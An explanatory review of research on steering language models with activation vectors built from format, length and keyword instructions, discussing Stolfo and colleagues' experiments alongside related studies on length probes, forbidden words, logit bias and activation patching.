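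Excluding the five types of instruction that take an argument makes the improvement larger. Gemma 2 2B then rises from 67.8 to 88.0 percent and Phi-3 Mini from 67.6 to 79.3 percent, while Mistral 7B gains only 1.8 points and Gemma 2 9B gains 4.6. For the two smaller models, using a vector with the instruction is therefore more promising than using a vector without it, if the loss in text quality is acceptable.

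The written instruction can also supply details that the vector lacks. The search found a usable layer for a set closing phrase in three models when the prompt included the instruction, and in none when it did not. This is probably because the instruction contains the phrase, so the vector only has to make the model more likely to use it.

It may seem odd that the vector adds anything when the prompt already contains the instruction, because the activation at the last token should already be near the target in equation 2. In the earlier example with two pairs, the activations with the instruction projected to 5.8 and 4.2, and the target was 5. Equation 2 would therefore lower the first by 0.8 and raise the second by 0.8, so the average change would be zero.

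Any benefit at the last prompt token would thus have to come from requests where the instruction had less effect than usual. The rest of the benefit would come from other tokens, especially those in the answer, where the activations may have moved away from the target. This fits the idea that steering counteracts drift, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

### What the two settings show about cause

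Prompts without a format instruction give clearer evidence that the vector causes the format, because the model cannot get the constraint from the prompt. If adding the vector makes the model answer an English request in German, the vector must carry information that the model can use to switch languages.

A steering vector might satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas, only because it disturbs the model. Almost any strong disturbance could make a model write shorter or stranger sentences, some of which would contain no commas. Adding a random vector of the same length would test for this. A random vector is much less likely to produce fluent German or an answer entirely in capitals, so those results are stronger evidence that the vector's direction matters.

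A failure in this setting is harder to interpret because the experiment tests only one direction per layer, computed from one token position and added with one rule for its strength. The model may still have a direction for JSON or titles, and a different strength or another way of computing the direction might work.

When the prompt includes the written instruction, an improvement shows that the vector can strengthen that instruction. It does not show that the vector contains the whole instruction, because the prompt may supply missing parts, such as the exact closing phrase. The layer may also differ between the settings with and without the written instruction. For lowercase in Phi-3 Mini, the search selected layer 18 without the instruction and layer 30 with it, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

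Neither setting shows that a model normally uses this direction to follow a written instruction. Adding the direction could produce lowercase even if the model usually produces it by another mechanism. To test whether the model relies on the direction, an experimenter would have to leave the instruction in the prompt, remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model stops complying.

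## Can a vector set the length of an answer?

Steering can make a model's answers shorter or longer, and a larger weight usually has a larger effect. It is much less clear that a vector can keep answers under a chosen limit, such as 100 words, when the prompt doesn't mention one.

### Conciseness and verbosity

A user can limit an answer to any number of sentences, words or lines, so making a vector for every possible limit is impractical. Averaging over many different limits would lose the specific numbers. Stolfo and colleagues instead made one vector for conciseness, from requests such as "The answer should be brief", and one for verbosity, from requests such as "Provide a long answer".

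These requests contain no numbers, so the vectors can't contain a particular limit. The researcher has to control the length through the steering weight or state the limit in the prompt.

For length, Stolfo and colleagues used a fixed weight instead of recalculating it at every token as they did for format. They used the average from equation 2 as a guide to the sensible range. Every activation therefore gets the same push, even if it already points strongly towards brevity. Researchers can increase the weight to get shorter answers.

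### Turning up the weight

Stolfo and colleagues tried several weights on 50 prompts without a length instruction. As they raised the weight of the conciseness vector, Phi-3 Mini's answers became shorter. They give one example in full, in which the prompt asks for a movie plot involving a dream, fist fighting and a superpower:

| Weight | Words | Sentences | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
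| 0 | 324 | 15 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 203 | 10 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 | 27.0 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 |

The word count falls at every step, but the number of sentences rises from 9 to 10 between weights 5 and 10. The sentence count can rise because steering makes the model write a different answer instead of cutting off the original one. The hero is called Alex at weight 0, Leo at 5, Elara at 10 and Lila at 20. At weight 40, the model still fits a complete plot, with a dream, a fight and a superpower, into a single sentence.

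No simple formula connects the weight to the length. The first 5 units of weight remove 96 words, the next 5 remove 25, the next 10 remove 122 and the last 20 remove 58. The percentage of words lost per unit also varies, at about 2 percent between weights 5 and 10 and about 9 percent between 10 and 20. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no one-to-one mapping between weight and sentence count. Someone who wanted a plot of 150 words would have to try weights between 10 and 20, and probably start again for the next prompt.

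Some of this irregularity comes from looking at a single prompt. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a smoother effect on average, using a direction taken from a probe rather than from an instruction. The probe is a simple formula trained to estimate from the model's activations how many tokens of the answer remain. Adding this direction at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,319 maths problems, changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the weight. One direction could both shorten and lengthen answers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues made a separate vector for each purpose. But at layer 16, the strongest push towards short answers made a quarter of them run on until they reached the token limit. The experiment did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

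The verbosity vector made Phi-3 Mini's answers to the same 50 prompts longer, and higher weights lengthened them more. A length count doesn't distinguish added detail from repetition. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) addresses a similar problem when using a vector made from verbose and terse prompts to lengthen a model's reasoning before its answer. It counts failed outputs separately, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures and failed outputs can be unusually long. Repetitive outputs could likewise inflate length measurements for ordinary answers, but Stolfo and colleagues do not describe a similar correction.

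Most of their results on length come from Phi-3 Mini alone, although a conciseness vector from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B also shortened the answers of its base version. Methods of controlling length don't always carry over to other models. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling the internal units most closely related to length up or down, without further training, changed the output length in models with standard multi-head attention. The same method worked poorly in models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share some of their computation. Steering vectors can still change the length of answers in a model of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, and its answers changed length when steered with the probe's direction.

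### At most n sentences

Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether the conciseness vector helps Phi-3 Mini obey a written limit. They used their 200 prompts with limits of 1 to 5 sentences and steered with a weight of 20. Steering significantly increased the share of compliant answers at all five limits.

The vector and its weight were the same for every limit. The prompt stated the limit, and the vector made the model more likely to stay below it. This is useful if a model tends to write too much despite the instruction, but it doesn't show that the vector can replace the instruction.

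An "at most" limit is also a lenient test, because shortening an answer can never break it. A one-sentence answer passes for all five values of n. In the movie example, a weight of 20 produced three sentences with no limit in the prompt, which would meet a limit of three, four or five. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general push towards brevity, regardless of the limit. Stolfo and colleagues measured the length of steered answers without a written limit, but they do not report how many would have met each limit.

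When the limit was five sentences, steering made the answers shorter overall, but they still varied somewhat in length and were not all reduced to one sentence.

A limit on the number of sentences only loosely limits the number of words, since a model can write longer sentences. In the movie example, the average sentence had 27 words at weight 20 and about 22 without steering. Stolfo and colleagues reported word counts for their steered answers but did not test word limits.

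### Exactly n sentences

Asking for an exact number of sentences is a harder test, because an answer can fail by being too short as well as too long. Stolfo and colleagues made a separate vector for each n from 1 to 5, using instructions such as "Answer using 4 sentences". They added each vector to Phi-3 Mini with a weight of 20 and left the matching instruction in the prompt. Steering significantly improved accuracy for four of the five values. When the target was four sentences, answer lengths also clustered more closely around four.

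This is better evidence that a vector can carry information about a particular length, but if Phi-3 Mini usually wrote more than four sentences when asked for four, any push towards brevity would also bring it closer to the target.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a vector that doesn't match the prompt, such as the vector for two sentences when the prompt asks for four. If the answers moved towards two sentences, and the vector for five moved them towards five, the vectors would contain something like a number. Steering with the general conciseness vector would be another useful comparison. Stolfo and colleagues report neither comparison, nor any test of the exact-length vectors without the written instruction.

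To see how the length instructions relate to each other inside the model, they took the activation differences for individual requests at layer 12, before any averaging, and plotted them with t-SNE. This method shows long lists of numbers as points on a flat plot, keeping similar lists close together where possible. The points formed a line running from requests for brevity to requests for three or more sentences.

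Such an ordering would help explain why adjusting one vector's weight can change the length gradually. But t-SNE can distort distances, so points that form a line on the plot may not lie along a straight line in the model's activations. Equal increases in weight also may not change the number of sentences equally. The larger numbers group together at one end, possibly because the model's state at the end of the prompt distinguishes "very short" from "longer" better than it distinguishes four sentences from five. A more direct check would be to project the activations for each n onto the conciseness direction and see whether the averages are in order.

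### A tendency is not a limit

A tendency to be brief makes answers shorter on average, whereas a length limit should shorten only the answers that exceed it.

Suppose the limit is 100 words and a model's answers to four prompts have 60, 150, 300 and 450 words. A steering weight that cuts each answer by 60 percent shortens them to 24, 60, 120 and 180 words. The average falls from 240 to 96 words, but two answers are still over the limit, and the first, which was already under it, has lost more than half its text. Getting the longest answer down to 100 words would take a cut of about 78 percent, which would leave the shortest with about 13 words.

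A steering vector added with a fixed weight gives the model the same push after 10 words as after 99, so the vector alone can't signal that a 100-word limit is near. Steering would shorten some answers by a larger percentage than others, but something else would still have to keep track of the length.

The probe in *How Much is Left?* could estimate the remaining length of an answer from the model's activations, so the activations seem to contain some information about when the answer will end. A vector might be able to change this information so that the answer ends at a target length. The existing results on conciseness show only that steering can change the length, not that it can produce a target length.

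Written limits are not reliable either. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer 330 questions in about 200 words each, without using steering vectors. The request reduced total tokens by 17.5 percent in Mistral 7B and by 68.4 percent in Qwen2.5 3B. A written number can also make a short answer longer, which a conciseness vector is not meant to do. In a smaller test, Alyosify and colleagues combined the request with a mechanism that encourages the model to stop early, and Mistral 7B's maths answers grew from 183 to 260 tokens. The mechanism can only end an answer sooner, so the increase must have come from the request.

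Software can enforce a strict maximum length by stopping the model, but the answer may be incomplete. When Alyosify and colleagues encouraged early stopping without checking whether the model had finished its sentence, 59.3 percent of the answers broke off. A conciseness vector can avoid this problem because it affects the whole answer, as in the one-sentence movie plot, but it does not guarantee a particular number of words.

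### Tests since 2024

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a vector made from a length instruction can make an answer meet a word count or an exact limit when the instruction is absent. Such a test may have appeared elsewhere. The results that Heyman and Vandeputte compare with the original study concern format, not length.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, comes closest to answering this question. Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with difference-in-means vectors and with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into simpler parts. Without a written instruction, the difference-in-means vectors achieved 95.6 percent accuracy for lowercase and 97.6 percent for JSON. The JSON result is surprising because Stolfo and colleagues found no usable layer for JSON in the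 same model without the instruction, and it's unclear why the results differ. But for limits on the number of sentences, Xie left the instruction in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a vector could impose the limit alone.

An example in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) also keeps the limits in the prompt, but shows what can happen when steering has to overcome a conflicting instruction. The system prompt asks for fewer than 5 words, while the user asks for the capital of China in at least 30. At low steering strengths, the model wrote long, fluent paragraphs about Beijing. At strength 7, it wrote shorter but still full sentences. At 8, it gave a generic statement with no useful information, and at 10 the text became incoherent. None of these strengths produced the one-word answer "Beijing", which would have met the system prompt's limit.

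## Can a vector make a model use or avoid a given word?

A vector can make a model more likely to use or avoid a particular word. To make a model avoid a word, Stolfo and colleagues got better results by subtracting the vector for "include the word fish" than by adding vectors made from instructions such as "ensure the word fish does not appear in the answer". Many of the vectors made from these avoidance instructions pushed the model towards the forbidden word.

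### One vector for each word

The instructions "include the word fish" and "include the word Congress" differ only in the word itself, so each word needs its own vector. With 20 base queries per keyword, making a vector takes 40 short runs, 20 with the instruction and 20 without, and no generated text, so a researcher can make one for a new word on demand. Prompting the model directly would require writing the instruction only once.

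The base queries Stolfo and colleagues use are often unrelated to the keyword. This matters little for the subtraction, because the query is the same on both sides, but it does affect what the model is doing when they record its activations. For example, at the end of a question about train timetables, "fish" is a very unlikely first word for the answer, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

### Getting a word into the answer

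Stolfo and colleagues tested whether steering could make Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B include a given word, using 86 prompts from IFEval with one required keyword each. Many of the original prompts had several keywords and were split into separate prompts, so some of the 86 share a base query and are not independent tests. Steering made both models include the word more often, with and without the written instruction. The researchers plot the accuracies and describe the increase only as notable.

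The test for inclusion is lenient because the word has to appear only once. With greedy decoding, the vector only has to make the word the top candidate at one point in the answer, whereas excluding a word means stopping it from becoming the top candidate at any point. The vector keeps promoting an included word after it has appeared, so a large weight can make the model repeat it.

The weights from equation 2 were sometimes too small to steer word use, especially in Gemma 2 2B. The average weight in that model was about 55 at layer 22 and 74 at layer 24, and Stolfo and colleagues searched values from 60 to 120. The small weights may come partly from prompts in which the model would have ignored the instruction. Measuring the target at the last token of the prompt may also contribute, because a model that has to use "fish" somewhere in its answer rarely has a reason to begin with it. The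 activations at that token may reflect only that the word should appear at some point, and matching them may not be enough to make it the next word.

The search for a better weight used words that were likely to appear in the answers anyway. Such words are a good test of exclusion, but they are easy to include, so a weight that works for them may be too small for a word that doesn't fit the request.

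### Why "do not use this word" can promote it

Stolfo and colleagues noticed the problem with exclusion when they inspected the vectors. At the end of its last layer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Applying the same calculation to a steering vector gives the tokens whose scores it would raise most if someone added it just before the output. For vectors made from exclusion instructions at layer 30 of Phi-3 Mini, the top tokens often included the forbidden word:

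| Forbidden word | Some of the tokens the vector favours most |
|---|---|
| books | books, Books, book |
| Europe | European, Europe |
| fish | fish, Fish, marine |
| water vapor | water, Water, agua |
| urbanization | urban, urb, rural |
| adult | youth, Child, Children |
| hypothesis | instead, Instead, invece |

The vectors for "adult" and "hypothesis" are exceptions. The "adult" vector favours words for young people, and the "hypothesis" vector favours "instead" in English and Italian, which is closer to what an instruction to avoid a word should do. These are selected examples, and Stolfo and colleagues do not report what share of all exclusion vectors promote the forbidden word.

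A likely explanation is that the extra sentence in the prompt both mentions fish and forbids it, so the difference in activations contains both. Suppose one number measures how far the activations point towards "fish" and a second measures how far they point towards "leave something out". An exclusion instruction might change them by (3, 2) and an inclusion instruction by (5, 0). Adding the exclusion vector would then move the activations 3 units towards "fish". The 2 units towards "leave something out" would help only if later layers combined them with the "fish" units to lower the score of "fish", and few layers are left when the vector is added near the end of the model. Subtracting the inclusion vector would move the activations 5 units away from "fish" without needing that step.

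Stolfo and colleagues found on their validation questions that subtracting inclusion vectors kept a word out more often than adding exclusion vectors did, and gave a better balance between accuracy and repetitive text. They then tested subtraction on 117 IFEval prompts that each forbid one word. Subtraction significantly reduced how often the word appeared, whether or not the prompt included the written instruction, but larger weights gradually lowered the quality of the answers.

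In one example, a user asks for the steps to document a "GM" in SAP, a business software package, and forbids the word "step". The model's answer contains "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with it. The user's question contains "steps", which makes the word especially natural to repeat. A program that looks only for the exact word "step" would miss the plural in the unsteered answer.

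None of these experiments pairs "do not use the word fish" with "use the word fish" and subtracts the second from the first. Both prompts mention fish, so the subtraction should largely cancel the mention and leave the difference between forbidding the word and requesting it. Panickssery and colleagues contrast opposite answers in a similar way for traits such as sycophancy.

### Does naming a word make a model more likely to use it?

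If an exclusion vector promotes a word because the instruction mentions it, the written instruction might sometimes promote it too. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) gave an early sign of this, reporting that chat models brought up a subject slightly more often when prompted to avoid it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied the effect in nine models. Their prompts give a topic, add "do not mention X", and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, X was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. This comparison doesn't show whether the ban itself matters, since a neutral sentence about X might have the same fading effect. In a more informative test, they switched off attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens,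 one at a time. They found that 26.7 percent of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 29.7 percent made it less likely, which fits the idea that a ban has two opposing effects inside the model.

The most detailed test so far, Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), complicates that explanation. Rana gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The instruction raised the word's probability in only about 16 percent of the questions. The rate was 27 percent when the model used the word anyway and 13 percent when it avoided it. Written bans therefore usually don't promote the forbidden word, at least in this model and with answers this short. The failures also don't happen simply because the model overlooks the "not", since it attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of the failures and 93 percent of the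 successes.

Many exclusion vectors may promote the word because the base queries were unrelated to it. Rana measured how probable each word was before the ban. For words with a probability of at least 0.8, the reported averages imply that the ban lowered it by about 0.56. For words below 0.2, the falls and rises nearly cancelled out. A ban can lower a word's probability only if the word was already likely. In the pairs that Stolfo and colleagues used, the keyword was almost never a plausible first word of the answer, so the difference between the prompts may have consisted mostly of the keyword being mentioned.

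Another of Rana's experiments supports this reading. Rana took the run with the ban and replaced the activations at the last token, one layer at a time, with those from the run without it. Where the ban had worked, replacing the activations in the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average. The activations at the last token can therefore encode suppression of the word, which difference-in-means could in principle pick up. If so, exclusion vectors should work better when they come from requests where the forbidden word is the expected next word, but nobody seems to have tested this.

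### Is a word vector just a logit bias?

A simpler way to make a model use or avoid a word is to add a number, called a logit bias, directly to the word's score. A large negative bias effectively bans the word. A sceptic could argue that a word vector does the same thing indirectly.

A steering vector added after the last layer acts almost like a logit bias, which adds a fixed amount to a chosen token's score. Let h be the final activation and w the list of numbers that the model uses to score "fish". Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the score is w·h. Adding the vector u with strength c changes it to w·h + c(w·u). The extra term is the same at every position in every text, as with a logit bias, but the vector also changes the score of every other token.

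Stolfo and colleagues add their word vectors a little earlier. To include a word, they use layer 24 in both Phi-3 Mini, which has 32 layers, and Gemma 2 2B, which has 26. To exclude a word, they use layer 28 in Phi-3 Mini and layer 22 in Gemma 2 2B. Only a few layers then remain to turn the vector into anything more complicated. However, they did not search earlier layers for word vectors, so the late position isn't evidence for the sceptic.

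Moving a vector by even a few layers might change its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained to improve reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors added at most layers changed the final activations in a similar way, but one added at the last layer changed them differently. Vectors that make a model use or avoid a word may not behave the same way.

A vector that inserts a word only where it fits could still be just a bias, because the effect of a bias also depends on context. Suppose a bias adds 6 to the score of "fish", which multiplies the odds of that word by about 400. A probability of 1 in 1,000 then rises to about 29 percent, but a probability of 1 in a million rises to only about 0.04 percent.

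This makes it harder to interpret the results in *AutoLexSteer* (2026), by Wang, Cowley and colleagues. They make word vectors from clues that never name the word. For "bank", they take the model's activations as it guesses a word from clues such as "money, finance, teller, account", and subtract its activations on clues for "treasury". Added at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for producing the target idea when the sentence suited it, and 0.18 when the sentence was about something unrelated. A logit bias could produce the same contrast.

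Their comparison with a cruder vector is better evidence that meaning matters. They took the lists of numbers that represent "bank" and "treasury" at the model's input, subtracted one from the other, and added the result at the same layer with the same strength. It scored only 0.43 on the suitable sentences and disrupted the text far more. So at middle layers, a word vector has to contain more than the word's identity. But the cruder vector uses input representations and does not change the output scores, so the comparison doesn't test against logit bias. It also doesn't show what happens at the late layers that Stolfo and colleagues use.

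#### Telling the two apart

A bias on the exact word "step" doesn't raise the score of "steps". The vectors in the table above also raise related forms, such as "book" for "books" and "European" for "Europe", and even a translation, "agua" for "water". The sceptic can add a bias to those tokens too, so these examples don't refute that view. A fair comparison would be to calculate how much the vector directly changes the score of every token, apply those changes as a bias to the unsteered model, and check whether its answers differ from the steered model's. Any difference would come from the vector's effect on the layers between where it is added and the output.

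The position of a word in an answer could show whether a vector only biases the model toward that word or also affects how it plans the answer. If a model has to mention fish in an answer about trains, a bias can only add "fish" where the word is already nearly plausible, or force it into a sentence where it makes no sense. A vector that also affects planning might lead the model to bring up the dining car first. When the vector is used to exclude a word, synonyms and related words could help show the difference. If subtracting the vector for "fish" makes the model avoid sea life altogether, the vector has affected more than one word. A simple ban on "steps" might also produce the change from "steps" to "guide" in the SAP example.

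No published study appears to have made this comparison for vectors derived from instructions. The nearest is *Don't Say It!* (2026), in which Candussio, Padovani and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian. In this game, a player describes a target word without using a list of forbidden words. For each forbidden word, they found the sparse-autoencoder feature that responded most strongly to it in the sentence "The forbidden word is ...". They then steered the model away from the average of these features at layer 29 of 34, without listing the forbidden words in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of 194 descriptions with each result:

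| Method | Exact forbidden word | Only a related form | Fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.1 | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Steering | 31.4 | 11.9 | 55.7 |
| Written instruction | 2.6 | 4.6 | 91.2 |
| Ban on matching tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |

Steering produced 38 percent of the improvement that the written instruction did, within the range that format vectors reached in Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun. The token ban did better than both steering and the written instruction.

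Steering seems to have reduced related forms as well as the exact words. Among descriptions that avoided the exact words, the share with a related form fell from about 26 to 17 percent. The share of all descriptions with only a related form hardly changed, but it also counts descriptions that lost the exact word and kept a related form. The token ban covered related forms too, so steering can't be compared with a ban on the exact words alone.

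The side effects differed more clearly. In a sample of the descriptions that Candussio and colleagues inspected, 45 percent of the steered ones had switched from Italian to another language, mostly English, French or Spanish, compared with 6 percent of those written under a ban. The gap is large, although the samples are small (the percentages match 13 of 29 descriptions and 4 of 63). Steering seems to have affected more than the scores of the forbidden words. The switch to other languages may also explain part of its success, because a description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word.

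## What information do the vectors carry?

A vector made from "answer in JSON" could encode a plan to write JSON, or little more than the fact that the prompt mentioned JSON. Stolfo and colleagues examined Phi-3 Mini's activations in three ways that don't require the model to generate text. They found traces of most of the instructions, but an instruction that left a clear trace did not always yield a vector that worked.

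### Traces of the instruction at the last token

Stolfo and colleagues began with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. They multiply the two vectors as for a projection, then divide by the length of each. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

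At every layer, the researchers compared the last-token activations of different queries that shared an instruction. The baseline was the same comparison between different queries with no instruction. If the last token held no information about the instruction, both comparisons should give about the same similarity. Activations were clearly more similar than the baseline when the queries shared the instruction to use quotation marks. The effect was stronger for the instruction to answer in Urdu, where two unrelated queries with the instruction had more similar activations than a single query with and without it.

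The baseline matters because even unrelated prompts can have very similar activations. All the prompts end with the same token, which probably gives their activations a large part in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they point in opposite directions once the shared 10 is removed. A clear rise above the baseline shows that the last token's activation holds some trace of the instruction, but that trace could represent the subject "Urdu" rather than an intention to write in it. A prompt that forbids Urdu might leave a similar trace.

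#### The tokens that a vector favours

Stolfo and colleagues also calculated which tokens each vector would make more likely if they added it just before the output, as they did for the exclusion vectors. These are some of their examples:

| Instruction | Layer | Some of the tokens the vector favours most |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 18 | [{, json, JSON |
| All capitals | 28 | PRO, TH, FOR, AND |
| Bullet points | 28 | bullet signs and asterisks |
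| German | 16 | die, im, dies |
| All lowercase | 18 | lower, lowest, russ |
| Hindi | 18 | Indian, raj, India |
| Urdu | 24 | Islam, Pakistan, Pak |

The vectors for capitals, bullet points and German favour tokens that would appear in an answer that follows the instruction. The vectors for lowercase, Hindi and Urdu mostly favour words associated with the instruction, such as "lower" for lowercase and "Pakistan" for Urdu. If the Urdu vector did nothing else, the model might write about Pakistan in English instead of answering in Urdu.

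These lists are a poor guide to which vectors work. The lowercase vector at layer 18 steers Phi-3 Mini well, and the search also found a usable layer for Urdu. It found no usable layer for JSON when the prompt omitted the written instruction, even though the JSON vector promotes the characters that a JSON answer might begin with.

One reason is that the calculation skips all the layers between the vector and the output. A vector added at layer 18 of Phi-3 Mini still passes through more than a dozen layers, which could turn "lower" into a preference for lowercase letters. The lists also show only the top-ranked tokens, whereas a preference for lowercase would affect thousands of tokens slightly.

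#### Tight and scattered clusters

An average can hide whether the differences behind it agree. Stolfo and colleagues therefore plotted the activation difference for each pair of prompts separately, at layer 20 of Phi-3 Mini, using t-SNE as they did for length. Some instructions formed distinct clusters, while others were spread out. The next table compares the clusters with the layer search in the same model:

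| Instruction | Differences in the plot | Usable layer without the written instruction | Usable layer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | distinct cluster | yes | yes |
| All lowercase | distinct cluster | yes | yes |
| Quotation marks around the answer | distinct cluster | yes | yes |
| JSON | distinct cluster | no | yes |
| Title in double angular brackets | distinct cluster | no | no |
| Set closing phrase | scattered | no | yes |
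| One of a few fixed replies | scattered | no | no |

Neither of the scattered instructions had a vector that worked alone. For the closing phrase, the cause is probably that each prompt asks for a different phrase. The vectors for JSON and titles also failed, even though each instruction formed a distinct cluster.

The clusters may partly reflect wording. Every JSON prompt is likely to contain the word "JSON", and whenever GPT-4o added a constraint to a query, its prompt included an example of the same type. If the added text is similar, the differences in activations between prompts with and without it should be similar too, even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. "All capitals" and "some words in capitals" lie close together in the plot, which suggests some grouping by meaning, though the two instructions also share much of their vocabulary.

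### Why a readable direction may not be enough

A researcher may be able to read an instruction from a direction in the activations even when adding that direction does not make the model follow the instruction. The later layers might not use the direction, or its effect might depend on something else as well.

Suppose a model writes JSON only when the product of two numbers, a from an early layer and b from a late one, is at least 10. Both numbers are 1 without an instruction to write JSON and 4 with it, which raises the product from 1 to 16. Measuring b is enough to tell whether the prompt contains the instruction. But raising b to 4 while a stays at 1 gives a product of only 4, so the model doesn't write JSON.

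In this example, b is readable and the model uses it, but b is not a sufficient cause. Nobody has shown that JSON works this way in Phi-3 Mini, but the example shows how a vector could favour the right tokens, form a tight cluster and still fail without the written instruction. If JSON does work this way, an instruction in the prompt could supply the missing part, which would explain why the same vector helps when the instruction is present.

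### Vectors from a tuned model in its base version

Stolfo and colleagues also tested what the vectors contain by moving them to a different model. They made format vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. For comparison, they steered each base model with vectors made from its own activations.

The vectors from the tuned models made both base models follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt included the written instruction. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors in both settings.

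A vector can transfer only if the two models use roughly the same direction for the same purpose and the base model has later layers that respond to it. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to have created the whole link between, say, the lowercase direction and lowercase text. This fits earlier studies, cited by Stolfo and colleagues, which found that tuning changes a model's weights little and reinforces mechanisms the model already has.

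It's less clear why the 2B base model responded better to the tuned model's vectors. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may form better representations of instructions because it is better at following them. A base model may often ignore "use lowercase letters", which would weaken its average difference. But the tuned model's vectors may also have been added with a larger weight, if both the direction and the target in equation 2 came from the tuned model. Adding both models' directions with the same weight would help separate these explanations.

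The transfer tests cover only one family of models and only move vectors between models of the same size. A vector from Gemma 2 9B has too many entries to be added directly to the 2B model. Stolfo and colleagues suggest learning a transformation that would map vectors from one model's activation space to another's, but they did not try it. Their results are evidence that a model and the version trained from it share a representation, but not that unrelated models represent "answer in JSON" in the same way.

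### Does an instruction act through one layer?

Stolfo and colleagues add each vector at a single layer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that one layer can capture all of an instruction's effects.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each size comes in three versions: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a further version trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. The prompts put the instruction before the query, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model has formed a usable summary of the instruction by the end of it, before seeing the query.

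#### Copying the end of an instruction

The main tasks come in pairs that use the same queries with different instructions. Given an adjective, the model has to state either its comparative form or its opposite. Given an animal, it has to state either its typical colour or whether it can fly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used four tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, on metaphors, implied answers, counting objects and sarcasm.

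They tested the summary by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another:

1. They ran the model on the instruction and query, and saved its activations at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop.
2. They ran it on the same query with a filler token in place of the instruction.
3. They repeated the second run, but replaced the filler token's activations at one or more layers with the saved ones.

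They then measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Their main score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. They preferred it to the answer's logit because a very large activation can raise the logits of all tokens at once.

Patching helped most at particular layers, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that patching combinations of layers had more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which they call superadditivity. The invented JSON example is also superadditive, since raising either number from 1 to 4 increases the product by 3, but raising both increases it by 15.

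#### How general is the effect?

The detailed scores in their appendix support superadditivity for some pairs of layers and contradict it for others. The table gives average gains in reciprocal rank:

| Model and task | Layers | Each layer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, can it fly? | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 each | 0.17 |
| 1B base, colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1B preference-trained, opposite | 0 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.07 |
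| 7B preference-trained, comparative | 8 and 9 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only the first of these pairs has a larger effect than the sum of its layers' separate effects. For opposites in the 1B model trained on example answers, layer 3 alone gained 0.14, as much as the best pair.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report highly significant t-tests for superadditivity in all models and tasks, but these tests are hard to rely on. They reduce each comparison to true or false and cover only the ten best-scoring combinations for each task. Some of those combinations contain only one layer, so there is no interaction between layers to test.

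Part of the effect may also come from the use of reciprocal rank as the score. Moving an answer from 100th to 10th place gains 0.09, while moving it from 10th to first gains 0.9. Two layers that each add the same amount to the answer's logit could therefore appear superadditive.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the effects of different layers don't simply add up. Neighbouring layers may hold much of the same information, so that patching both adds little to patching one, while more distant layers may hold different parts of the information. Either way, testing one layer at a time can give a misleading picture of how the instruction works.

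Adding a vector at one layer changes that layer and later ones, but it can't supply a signal that an earlier layer would normally provide. If following an instruction requires signals at several layers, even the best single-layer vector may reproduce only part of the effect. This is a reason to doubt that single-layer addition fully explains how instructions work, though it can be enough for some instructions, such as writing in lowercase.

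This experiment differs considerably from format steering. Its tasks call for a word, letter or number, not a JSON object or a text without commas. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched a single token before the query, whereas Stolfo and colleagues extracted their vectors after the whole prompt and added them at every token. Whether format instructions also depend on combinations of layers remains untested.

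#### Reading the task and restoring it

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested how easily they could read the task from the same kind of activations. They wrote about 200 versions of each instruction with a language model's help, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that separates groups with straight boundaries. The probe identified the task with more than 98 percent accuracy in both base and tuned models.

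The last token of an instruction can identify the task almost perfectly without being enough to make the model perform it. The gain from patching would be almost 1 if the correct answer rose from far down the ranking to first place. The largest average gain listed is 0.22, which required patching three layers at once, and the best gains for several BIG-bench tasks were close to zero.

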